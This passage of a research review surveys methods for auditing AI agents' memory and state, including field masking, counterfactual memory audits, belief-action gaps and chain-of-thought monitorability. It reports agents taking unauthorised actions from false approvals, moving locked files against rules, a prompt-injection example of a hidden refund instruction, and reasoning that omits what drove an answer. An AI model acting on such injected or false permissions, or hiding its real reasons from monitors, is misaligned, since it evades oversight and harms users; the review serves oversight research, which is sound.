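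On a new set of tasks, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b included a made-up restriction. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. The real rates may be higher, because the two AI models that confirmed the errors read only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

In one case, someone approved a change of name and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary listed the approval as still valid, subject to a condition. An agent continuing from this summary changed the name in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent never changed the name. Over 120 such runs, removing false approvals cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, and in a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to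 11 of 48 runs.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence about where approval requirements come from cut the share of summaries with false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

A state-update program could end up with the same false permission. If it had a pattern for approvals but none that matched the wording of the withdrawal, the permission would stay in the state. The agent might then act just as wrongly, but an auditor could see from the code that no pattern matched the withdrawal and work out which other withdrawals the program would miss.

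### Checking a record against the history

Chu's ledger makes checking easy, but most agents have nothing like it. Without one, an auditor has to search the earlier history for evidence that supports a memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* does this with a two-stage audit called DerivAudit, which it applied to 400 memories that models had written about two collections of long conversations. The judges first checked a memory's citations, then saw up to 12 more passages that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversations.

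The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In both, the wider search found support for about 60% of those memories. An auditor who relied on the citations alone would have wrongly suspected more than 100 of the 400 memories.

About a fifth of the memories remained unsupported even after the wider search. In one example, Sharon Brown says in the conversations that she hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she has supportive friends and contacts. In the stored memory, she is already building the academy with their support. Each part has some basis in the conversations, but the memory presents her hope as a fact and links her friends and contacts to the academy, which nobody had done.

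Unsupported memories are hard to keep out of the store. When three language models were used to screen memories, they admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. Giving the models more of the history helped them keep sound memories, but two of the three then also admitted more unsupported ones. When the researchers asked one model to check four further details, all of them true, the share of sound memories it accepted fell from 93% to 3%.

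Repeated rewriting seems to make memories less reliable. When Gemma-4-31B first extracted memories, 16% misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. After four rounds of rewriting, 78% did. The memories being compared also changed from round to round, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Models also made most of the judgments about what counted as supported, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

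### What an auditor can recover from a memory store

While DerivAudit looks for the evidence behind a stored memory, *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether known facts can be found in the memory. The study used 50 simulated users, each with a hidden profile of 31 items, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects the person's decisions. An agent helped each user with ordinary tasks that gave these items a chance to come up. Another model then tried to reconstruct the profile from the agent's memory alone, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1.

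The agents completed about 99.9% of the tasks even with no memory, so task success did not measure what they had stored. Three of the memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 when the reconstructing model could read the whole store, and between 0.47 and 0.54 when it saw only the five items that the system's search returned for each question. Preferences were the easiest to recover through the search, at 0.72 to 0.74, while one-off past events scored 0.24 to 0.35.

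The highest score for a whole store, 0.624, went to a system that saved every turn of the conversation. It lost nothing, so forgetting can't explain its missing points. Either the user never revealed the item, or the reconstructing model failed to infer it. The drop in score from the whole store to search results is better evidence of a problem with the memory itself. Saved turns were also harder to search than rewritten notes, scoring 0.503 against 0.540 for the notes.

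Reading a whole store may also be impractical. A fourth system saved more text than the reconstructing model's context window could hold, and its score fell to 0.13.

### Discarding history without deleting it

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues divide the provenance of a stored item into its source, its time and the transformation that produced it. A state-update program shows the transformation, because anyone can read the line of code that writes an entry. If the state is saved after every step, an auditor can also find the time. But the program doesn't keep the source, which is the original observation.

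Suppose the state lists a potato as hot. The program for heating tasks may have read a confirmation, or it may have relied on the command alone, as described earlier. Only the original reply shows which it did. If nobody kept that reply, the auditor knows how the entry could be wrong but can't find out whether it is.

Keeping a copy of the raw history on disk would not reduce the token savings in Chittepu and colleagues' design, because those savings all come from keeping the history out of the policy input. They note that the raw history "need not be retained" once the program has updated the state, which is true for the agent, since it never reads the history again. Tirmazi and colleagues observe that coding-agent software often already stores the full transcript while showing the model only the compacted version.

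A full log takes little storage. The longest model input in the BabyAI tests, 27,500 tokens, is about a tenth of a megabyte of text at four characters per token. The log needs to include the instruction, every action and observation, and the version of the program that was running, so that an auditor can recompute the states. The surrounding software should write the log, because an agent's own account could contain the same errors as its summaries.

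Designers also have to decide whether the agent itself may search the log. Searching can help. In Woolford and Suzuki's main experiment, six runs with TC recovered the original plan by looking it up, and five of them followed it at once. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agents where to find it, no model's benchmark scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Access also makes auditing harder, because the printed state is no longer a complete record of what the agent carried forward. The software would also have to log every search and its results.

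A full log can also contain private information that a user later wants removed. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should extend to everything derived from the deleted item. Under this rule, removing a message means deleting it from the log along with any entry based on it in the agent's state, and provenance links help to find both. Nobody can check an entry against its source once the source is gone, so whoever runs the agent has to decide how long to keep logs and what to do with entries that outlast them.

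## Testing which parts of memory the agent's actions depend on

A saved state shows what information an agent had at a given step, but not which entries it used. To investigate this, Chittepu and colleagues counted how often the agent mentioned each kind of entry, and they hid entries to see whether it could still complete its tasks. The two methods often give different results, and an auditor who relied on mentions alone would miss some of the entries that matter most.

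### Counting mentions and hiding fields

The agent writes out its reasoning before each action. For every step of the held-out tests, the researchers checked whether the reasoning or the action named something stored in each field. For example, if the agent wrote that it had already searched the shelf, that would presumably count as a mention of the list of searched places. They found about four mentions per step in ALFWorld and about two in ScienceWorld.

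They then used field masking, which hides one group of fields at a time from the policy. At every step, the program updates its full state as usual, and the system gives the policy only a copy of that state with the chosen group deleted. The program works from the full state again at the next step.

This keeps the program's own records correct. For example, the Clean & Place program marks a task as done only if the object is clean. If the program lost its cleanliness flags too, it would get the completion entry wrong, and nobody could tell whether the missing flags or the wrong entry had caused a failure.

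The tests used the 213 held-out tasks of the eight structured programs, which cover every task type except Two Objects and Forces. When the researchers ran the masking software without hiding anything, the success rate matched the original, so the software itself did not cause the drops.

| Group of fields | Share of mentions, ALFWorld | Share of mentions, ScienceWorld | Change in success when hidden, in points (95% interval) |
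|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and control | 2.4% | 11.1% | −36.1 (−42.3 to −29.7) |
| Recent observations | 10.5% | 10.9% | −29.3 (−36.6 to −22.1) |
| Places explored | 20.4% | 0% | −29.1 (−35.6 to −22.7) |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | 42.5% | −15.5 (−20.3 to −10.6) |
| Last action and result | 2.8% | 13.4% | −10.0 (−17.1 to −2.9) |
| Inventory | 3.8% | 4.8% | −8.5 (−12.8 to −4.3) |
| Current location | 16.3% | 7.3% | −5.2 (−9.7 to −0.8) |
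| Target and goal | 22.8% | 10.0% | +0.5 (−3.3 to +4.1) |

In ALFWorld, the agent mentioned progress fields least often and the goal most often. Yet hiding progress fields reduced success the most, while hiding the goal made no measurable difference. The comparison is rough because the success figures combine both environments and not every program has fields in every group. But the mismatch is too large to treat how often the agent mentions a field as a measure of how much its actions depend on it.

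The same problem arises with memories that an agent retrieves from a store. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that retrieval counts can't distinguish a memory that helps from one that the agent merely retrieves often.

### The flags that the agent never names

The clearest case is Clean & Place, whose program flags each object that the agent has cleaned. The agent never explicitly named these flags, but when Chittepu and colleagues hid them, its success rate fell from 73% to 4% (about 2 of the 46 tasks). The agent still found and picked up the object, but then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

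A simplified state shows why. Before the agent washes the apple, the policy reads:

```
{"loc": "sinkbasin 1", "held": "apple 1"}
```

After the washing, the program's full state is:

```
{"loc": "sinkbasin 1", "held": "apple 1",
 "clean": {"apple 1": true}}
```

Hiding the flag gives the policy the same text it had before the agent washed the apple. The instruction still requires a clean apple, so the agent washes it again.

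A count of mentions can easily miss the flag because the flag contains so little text. For example, an agent that reads the flag and writes "now I should go to the fridge" has used it without naming it.

With the flag missing, the agent repeated the one action that the flag would have signalled it to stop, which is good evidence that it normally relies on the flag's content. If it had wandered around the kitchen or typed invalid commands, the missing field might simply have confused it.

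A moderate drop in the table may come from a severe failure in one type of task. Clean & Place has 46 of the 213 tasks, so a 69-point drop there would lower the average over all eight task types by about 15 points, even if nothing changed in the other seven.

### Why hiding the goal made no difference

Hiding the goal field did no harm because the agent could still read the instruction in its prompt. The field was redundant, but the information in it was still relevant, since an agent can't put an apple in the fridge without knowing that this is its task. To test whether the agent needs the information, researchers would have to remove it from the prompt as well.

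Masking a field tests whether the agent needs it, given everything else in the input. If hiding a field has no effect, an auditor should look for another copy of the information before concluding that the agent didn't use it.

Two fields in a state can also substitute for each other. In Cool & Place, the program records whether the object is cold and the phase of the task, which changes from "transform" to "place" once the agent is holding the cold object. The agent can infer either field from the other, so hiding only one might show no effect, even though hiding both could leave the agent cooling the same object repeatedly.

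Chittepu and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding whole groups, but substitutes can belong to different groups. The published results cover hiding only one group at a time, not any of the 28 possible pairs of the eight groups.

The results also don't measure each group's share of the agent's success. The seven drops add up to about 134 points, although the agent solves only about 82% of these tasks with the full state. A task may need several fields at once, in which case hiding any one of them is enough to make the agent fail.

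It can be impossible to work out how much each memory contributed to an agent's scores, even from a very large log. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* proves this for agents that retrieve the same number of memories every time. Suppose an agent always retrieves three, and someone explains each score as a baseline plus a value for each memory retrieved. Raising every memory's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.3 would fit the log equally well. To determine the values, they would need runs with different numbers of memories, not just more runs of the same kind.

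Testing each entry alone and with the others can reveal entries that can substitute for each other. *ReplayLens* (2026), a paper on how agents use records of past outcomes, mentions a method, CAMEO, that makes this comparison. In the cooling example, the phase and the object's condition would each help when tested alone but add little when the other was present.

### What a missing field looks like to the agent

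Because the programs omit entries that don't apply, deleting a field can introduce false information as well as remove true information. For example, if the cleanliness flag is deleted after the agent washes something, its absence in effect indicates that the agent has not cleaned anything.

Other deletions may produce states that the program would never write, such as one with no location. If the agent then does badly, the cause could be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

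Replacing a field's content can help separate these explanations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* with agents that learn from earlier tasks. These agents can draw on full records of past runs and short written lessons. The researchers removed each kind of memory, replaced it with material from unrelated tasks, shuffled the steps in the records, or swapped the lessons for strings of symbols.

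One agent worked on simulated websites with a memory that held only written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols made little difference. The agent seemed to benefit more from having some text in that place than from what the text meant.

Full records affected success much more than written lessons did. In ALFWorld, a team of agents using Qwen3-235B succeeded on 78.4% of tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one set of the team's records with unrelated ones, success fell to 47.8%. When they replaced the written lessons with symbols, success was 77.6%, one task fewer out of 134.

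These lessons were general advice from earlier tasks, while a state holds facts about the current one. Agents may well treat the two differently, and the repeated cleaning suggests that they read some state fields closely. But if success drops when a field is deleted, that is not enough to show that the agent used the field's content. A stronger test would also replace the content with a plausible but wrong value and check whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

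### From averages to a single decision

Field masking hides a group of fields for the whole task, so it can't show at which step the group mattered. The cleanliness flag matters when the agent is at the sink with a clean apple, but not while it is still looking for the apple. The agent may also choose a worse action because a field is missing but recover later, which leaves the success rate unchanged.

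Language models are poor at finding the cause of a single failure by reading the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark for this kind of task, the best accuracy at naming the responsible step is only about 14%. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and calls the refund tool. The mistake is the decision, though the call that carries it out looks like the mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* proposes changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes.

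### Two pasts and an identical present

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to memory. Its Counterfactual Memory Audit tests a single decision by changing only what a robot remembers. The robots' memories are numerical records of past observations rather than readable, program-like states. The results therefore don't show how well agents use such states, but the same test design can be applied to them.

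In a task called Put Back, a robot picks up a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. The researchers create two histories in which the block came from different trays. They then put the robot in the same situation in both, with identical camera images, joint positions and instructions, and with both trays empty, so it can identify the right tray only from memory.

The test compares the policy's next movements under each of the two memories, using the same random numbers both times so that any difference must come from the memory. It then checks whether the movements differ, whether they head for the correct tray for each memory, and whether these results hold for every set of random numbers tried.

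The simulated robot had completed all 20 ordinary Put Back tasks before the audit. In the audit, its movements changed with its memory in all 64 pairs of histories. It headed for the correct tray in 73% of decisions and the wrong one in 20%, and the rest were unclear. The robot made six decisions for each pair, because each of the two memories was tested with three sets of random numbers. It got all six right in only 20 of the 64 pairs.

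The robot chose correctly only 11.5% of the time when the block belonged at one location, but between 86.5% and 97.9% of the time at the other three. An auditor who knew only the average accuracy would trust most decisions too little and those for the first location far too much.

In another task, Swap, the robot has to exchange two identical blocks using three trays, and at one point the right tray for a block depends on the earlier moves. The robot had completed 19 out of 20 ordinary Swap tasks. In all 24 pairs, its movements changed with its memory, by slightly more on average than in Put Back, but it headed for the same tray whichever memory it had. Because the two histories called for different trays, it was right exactly half the time, and no pair was reliable.

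Testing only whether memory changed the action would have given the same result for both tasks. In Swap, the memory changed the arm's path but not the choice that mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the route of an earlier detour, which shouldn't matter to the robot's choice of tray. The robot chose the correct tray about 75% of the time with either route. A control like this helps show that the robot responds to the relevant part of its past and not to just any difference in its memory.

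Their work also shows how a single-decision test can miss a real dependence. Partway through ordinary Put Back runs, they replaced the robot's memory with one from a run with a different target. With each of two policies, the robot then committed to the new memory's target in all 48 continued runs. But when they replaced the memory early in the run and looked only at the movements shortly afterwards, they couldn't tell which target the robot would choose. An auditor who finds no change in the next action should therefore let the agent continue for a while before ruling out an effect.

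Auditors could also easily mistake chance for an effect of memory unless they fix the random numbers or repeat the test many times. On a physical two-armed robot, changing the random numbers altered the planned joint movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did.

### Answers with and without a memory

Researchers have run simpler comparisons of this kind on text agents. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) used 87 questions about long conversations. For each memory that might be relevant, a model answered the question without any memory, with that memory alone, and with an altered copy of it. A program then scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one.

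Useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.307. Irrelevant memories lowered it by 0.009, and memories that Srivastava made deliberately misleading lowered it by 0.033. The model's answers scored only 0.027 lower with altered copies of the useful memories than with the originals, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the exact text.

This test adds one memory to an empty input, whereas field masking removes one group from a full state. Adding memories one at a time can show that two interchangeable memories are each useful, but it misses memories that help only in combination. The scoring also requires a known correct answer. An auditor investigating a past mistake may have one, but an agent deciding which memory to use normally doesn't.

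Two answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the memory. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate check. Its system determines whether an assistant should keep a memory by comparing the assistant's responses to invented future requests with and without that memory. Suppose a user once asked for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant stored the false claim that the user is vegetarian. A request for a steakhouse for the user's own birthday would be a revealing test.

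One model judges which response is better without knowing which one used the memory, and another judges whether the memory caused the difference. With both judges, the system matched users' own decisions about what to keep in 75.2% of 1,079 cases. Without the check on causation, it matched only 55.1%. The full system is only slightly better than keeping every memory, which would have matched 72.2% of the decisions. But the large drop without the causation check supports checking whether the memory was responsible before drawing conclusions from a changed response.

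### Flipping one flag

An auditor could run a similar test on a program's state. The example below uses invented results. An agent has to put a clean apple in the fridge. It has washed the apple and now walks from the sink to the fridge. The auditor wants to know whether the apple's cleanliness flag led to that move.

The auditor takes the saved state from that step and makes a copy with one value changed:

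```
{"loc": "sinkbasin 1", "held": "apple 1", "clean": {"apple 1": true}}
{"loc": "sinkbasin 1", "held": "apple 1", "clean": {"apple 1": false}}
```

Because the model samples its responses, the auditor gives each version to the policy 20 times and records the next action. The results might look like one of these:

| With "true" | With "false" | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the fridge 19 times | Washes the apple 18 times | The move depended on the flag, and the agent responds to it correctly |
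| Goes to the fridge 19 times | Goes to the fridge 19 times | The agent would probably have gone to the fridge anyway |
| Goes to the fridge 19 times | Goes to a countertop 18 times | The move depended on the flag, but the agent doesn't respond to it correctly |

This is much easier than the robot audit because the auditor can edit one readable value instead of reconstructing two physical histories. As a control, the auditor could change an entry that shouldn't matter, such as a knife's location, and check that the agent still goes to the fridge.

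One problem is that the program may be unable to produce the edited state. The printed Clean & Place code writes "true" after a successful cleaning but has no line that writes "false". In Cool & Place, changing only the object's condition would leave the phase at "place", so the two entries would contradict each other and the policy might follow either.

The auditor can avoid this by editing the log instead of the state. They replace the reply that confirmed the washing with "Nothing happens" and run the program over both versions of the log. All the entries that depend on the washing then change together. This tests whether the move depended on the agent's record of the washing as a whole, whereas an edit to the state tests a single entry.

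*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on an agent that retrieves advice from earlier tasks and rewrites it to fit its current situation. The researchers had a language model change each situation slightly so that the advice no longer applied, producing 1,000 such cases from ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent rejected the advice in 6.4% of the edited cases, compared with 0.6% of the originals. It left the advice unchanged in 37.3% of the edited cases, compared with 46.0% of the originals, so it often failed to respond when a relevant fact had changed. The researchers edited the agent's surroundings rather than its memory, and they examined only the rewritten advice, not the actions that followed.

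An auditor also needs the same model and prompt that the agent used to flip a flag and see what the agent does. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the auditor can still recompute every state from the log but can't find out what the agent would have done given a different state.

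## Why an accurate state record may not explain an action

A state-update program has finished its work before the agent decides anything. The language model reads the finished state, usually writes some reasoning, and then picks an action. Chittepu and colleagues write this last step as

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ).

The policy π gives each possible action a probability that depends on the state sₜ, and the system draws the agent's action aₜ from those probabilities. An auditor can read the state and the code that produced it, but the probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers fixed in training that the program doesn't describe.

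Chittepu and colleagues call a learned program a "readable hypothesis about the information required by the agent". The program describes what the agent may need to know, but their results show that having this information is often not enough. In Classification tasks, the full-history agent failed more than half the time, even though its input still contained everything it had seen. Lost records therefore can't explain these failures, although the agent may sometimes have overlooked the relevant part of its input.

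*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines this problem by pairing each decision in ALFWorld with separate factual questions about the same state. A model called JEV, which responds without writing out its reasoning, answered the factual questions almost perfectly. Yet telling it the next sub-goal raised its decision score by 16 points, while adding more facts did not have the same effect.

This may help explain why hiding the progress fields hurt performance so much in the masking tests. An entry like "phase: pickup" records a fact about the task but also indicates what the model should do next. When a program writes such an entry, part of the decision happens in code that an auditor can read, but the rest still happens inside the model.

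### A correct table of locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how much an accurate record helps. Their agent manages a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gets at most eight turns, with one command per turn.

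The first message says whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and names the file, but not its new state. If beta.log starts unlocked and the job flips it once, it is now locked, but no message states this, so the agent has to work it out or use a turn to check. A few lines of code could track the locks perfectly by reversing the stored value at each announcement.

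Mouseli and Moayedi used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose written reasoning they could switch on and off. For each model, they saved 400 points from earlier runs. At each point, they varied the text just before the model's next command and counted how often the model tried to move or delete a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations per attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, violations per attempt |
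|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning written for a different run | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Models given the table still tried to move files that it listed as locked. They could read the table, since they answered direct questions about the locks almost perfectly. The table also made them act more often. With it, Qwen3-8B checked locks 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but violations rose from 21 to 32 because it made so many more attempts.

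Without the table, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times in complete runs without reasoning. In 106 of those cases, the latest explicit information in its input was that the file was locked, and no flip had followed, so losing track of the locks was not the main problem even here.

An auditor with only the table would see a correct record followed by a forbidden command. Chittepu and colleagues' agents read a state and then reason about it, but none of the experiment's five conditions combined the table with reasoning. So the experiment shows that an accurate record isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that agents ignore such records when they reason.

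### Notes that go out of date

In Chittepu and colleagues' design, the state-update program never receives the agent's written reasoning, so none of it carries over to the next step. Mouseli and Moayedi's complete runs suggest that this does little harm in short tasks. Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning, 1.9% when it reasoned at every turn and the system then deleted the reasoning, and 1.4% when the system kept it. Keeping the reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn runs, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

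Outdated notes can also lead an agent to act wrongly. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file had been locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it could not. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 17 cases with the notes.

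They also measured how reliably the announcement changed the agent's behaviour in the right direction, with 1 meaning that it always did and 0 that it made no overall difference. These tests included cases where the flip unlocked a file. With notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11. With fresh reasoning, the scores rose to 0.33 and 0.31. Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases.

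A state-update program should avoid stale notes by overwriting the entry. But if it misses the announcement, the consequences could be worse than in this experiment, where the full history stayed in the prompt and the model could go back to it when reasoning afresh.

### When the reasoning and the history disagree

To test whether the models acted on their reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. Each model wrote its reasoning for both versions, and the researchers then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

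With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the version where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Changing the history but not the reasoning changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

The models' results differed more when a flip had changed the lock since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 without it.

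The researchers also tried a much smaller edit, reversing only the reasoning's explicit statements about the file's lock. Across both models, this changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one case, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The models seem to have acted on the plan in the reasoning rather than on the facts listed beside it.

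The edit came after the model had written its plan, so the facts may still have shaped the plan. In the flag-flipping test described earlier, an auditor who changes "clean" from true to false should therefore let the agent write new reasoning. If the old reasoning stays in the input, the agent may carry out the old plan, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the flag had no effect.

Asking the model about the state doesn't solve the problem either, because a correct answer can come from a different process than the one behind the action. Mouseli and Moayedi copied parts of the model's internal activity from a run with a locked file into a run with an unlocked one. The model's answer to a question about the lock depended mostly on activity at the words of the question, while its command depended much more on activity from the earlier history.

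All this evidence comes from two small models from the same developer, tested in one small environment. The models always had access to the history, so the experiments don't show how an agent with only a compact state would behave.

### The gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured a similar mismatch in a task that requires no memory. A model, gpt-oss-20b, has to cross a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key.

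Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position, the key and the door from the model's internal activity. The probes give a probability for each possible state, and the researchers treat these probabilities as the agent's belief. They also inferred from the agent's choices how much it seemed to value each state.

The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not choosing the best action according to its own estimated belief and values. For an action a, the formula is

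R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s, and g is the value of that state. E averages over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the estimated belief. The maximum is over all available actions a′.

Suppose the belief gives an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Going right is worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, so its average value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Going up is worth 2 and 4, for an average of 2.4. If the agent goes up, the gap is 1.8. If it goes right, the gap is zero, even if it turns out to be in the second cell.

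Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The agent's actions became more consistent with its estimated belief, but apparently not because it had a more precise estimate of its location. Its estimated belief became less precise. On states left out of their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

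The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers fitted separate value estimates for actions taken before and after reasoning, which predicted only 29% and 45% of the agent's actions in new states. With four possible moves, 29% is close to guessing. Also, the information a probe can extract from the model's activity isn't necessarily information the model uses.

In three simpler cases, which can be judged without value estimates, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. An auditor would find no error in those reports. But the researchers asked in separate calls to the model, so the answers may include information that played no part in the original decision. The three cases also came from a small set chosen mostly for its failures, so they don't show how common this mismatch is.

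Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions for which they had reports about the grid. Only 14 of those changes coincided with a correction or a new mistake in the model's reports of six facts about the current state.

The problem also occurs outside games. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a test of Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by doctors. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could separate dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous cases.

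### Does the written reasoning fill the gap?

Saving the agent's reasoning along with its state can make an action easier to predict, but may not explain it. In the file experiment, the reasoning would have been a much better guide to the next command than the table of locks. However, other experiments show that models often reach the same answer whatever the reasoning contains.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a model might write out its reasoning because it needs to or just because it tends to. A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. On a hard enough task, then, the model has to write out some of its work. On an easier one, it can reach its answer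 internally, and the text may be optional.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a mathematical result about the first case. If a model's reasoning is replaced with text produced using limited computation and without reading that reasoning, the model's accuracy falls to the most it could achieve on the task without reasoning, however it was trained. Any accuracy above that limit must therefore depend on the content of the reasoning. The row of dots in the file experiment is close to this kind of replacement, and violations were about as frequent with the dots as with no reasoning.

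Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the role of reasoning changes with difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. A right answer meant the model had either ignored the mistake or corrected it. They counted a wrong answer as following the mistake, and the table shows how often that happened.

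| Type of question | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma almost always ignored mistakes in school mathematics, so its answers there mostly did not depend on its written steps. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, it followed the mistake 64.5% of the time. Llama showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, followed far fewer mistakes, and the rate did not rise steadily as problems got harder.

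The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers, they counted 24% as following the mistake, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Difficulty still mattered, since the same check found 15% for general knowledge and zero for school mathematics.

Some models settle on an answer before their written reasoning appears to reach it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces a model's reasoning with an ellipsis or with an argument for the opposite answer, and reports that on its tasks, models often produce their reasons after choosing an answer. In a typical decision in Okcu and colleagues' grid, the agent's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent later stated its choice in writing, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled.

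The second half can still matter. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence recommending the agent's second choice, the agent usually switched. Even when it had been at least 95% sure of its final move, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The text could therefore change the decision, although it may not have done so in the original run.

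### What the reasoning leaves out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements for faithful reasoning: the reasoning must contain enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the answer must depend on it. Reasoning can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it can affect an answer and still omit something important.

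Misleading hints illustrate the second requirement. A model may change its answer to match one suggested in the prompt, with or without mentioning the hint. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B only 54.3%. An auditor reading the DeepSeek model's reasoning would often not learn why the answer changed.

The cleanliness flag in Clean & Place may be a similar case. The agent never named it, but almost always failed without it.

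Looking inside the model only partly helps to explain its actions. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it reasoned first. When the overlap was large, removing the shared features was only 8% more likely than average to have a large effect on the answer. Some features that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

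Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring models by reading their reasoning. It also reports that training can make reasoning more useful to monitors, but leaves open whether the gains would survive further training.

For now, an auditor can use the agent's reasoning as a source of explanations to test. If the agent gives a flag as its reason for an action, the auditor can flip the flag and see whether the action changes. Korbak and colleagues warn against concluding that an agent is safe because its reasoning looks harmless, since the harmful part may not be in the text.

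### What the state can rule out

A state record can be strong evidence of what did not cause an action. Suppose two different histories lead to the same state, and the rest of the prompt is also the same. The model then receives identical input and has the same probability of choosing each action, so the differences between the histories can't have affected its choice.

The mug task gives an example. When the agent found a mug on the countertop, the program removed the unsearched cabinet from the state. Suppose the agent has now picked up the mug, and the state is as follows, with the "held" and "phase" entries invented for this example:

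```
{"target": "mug", "dest": "coffeemachine 1",
 "loc": "countertop 1", "held": "mug 2", "phase": "place",
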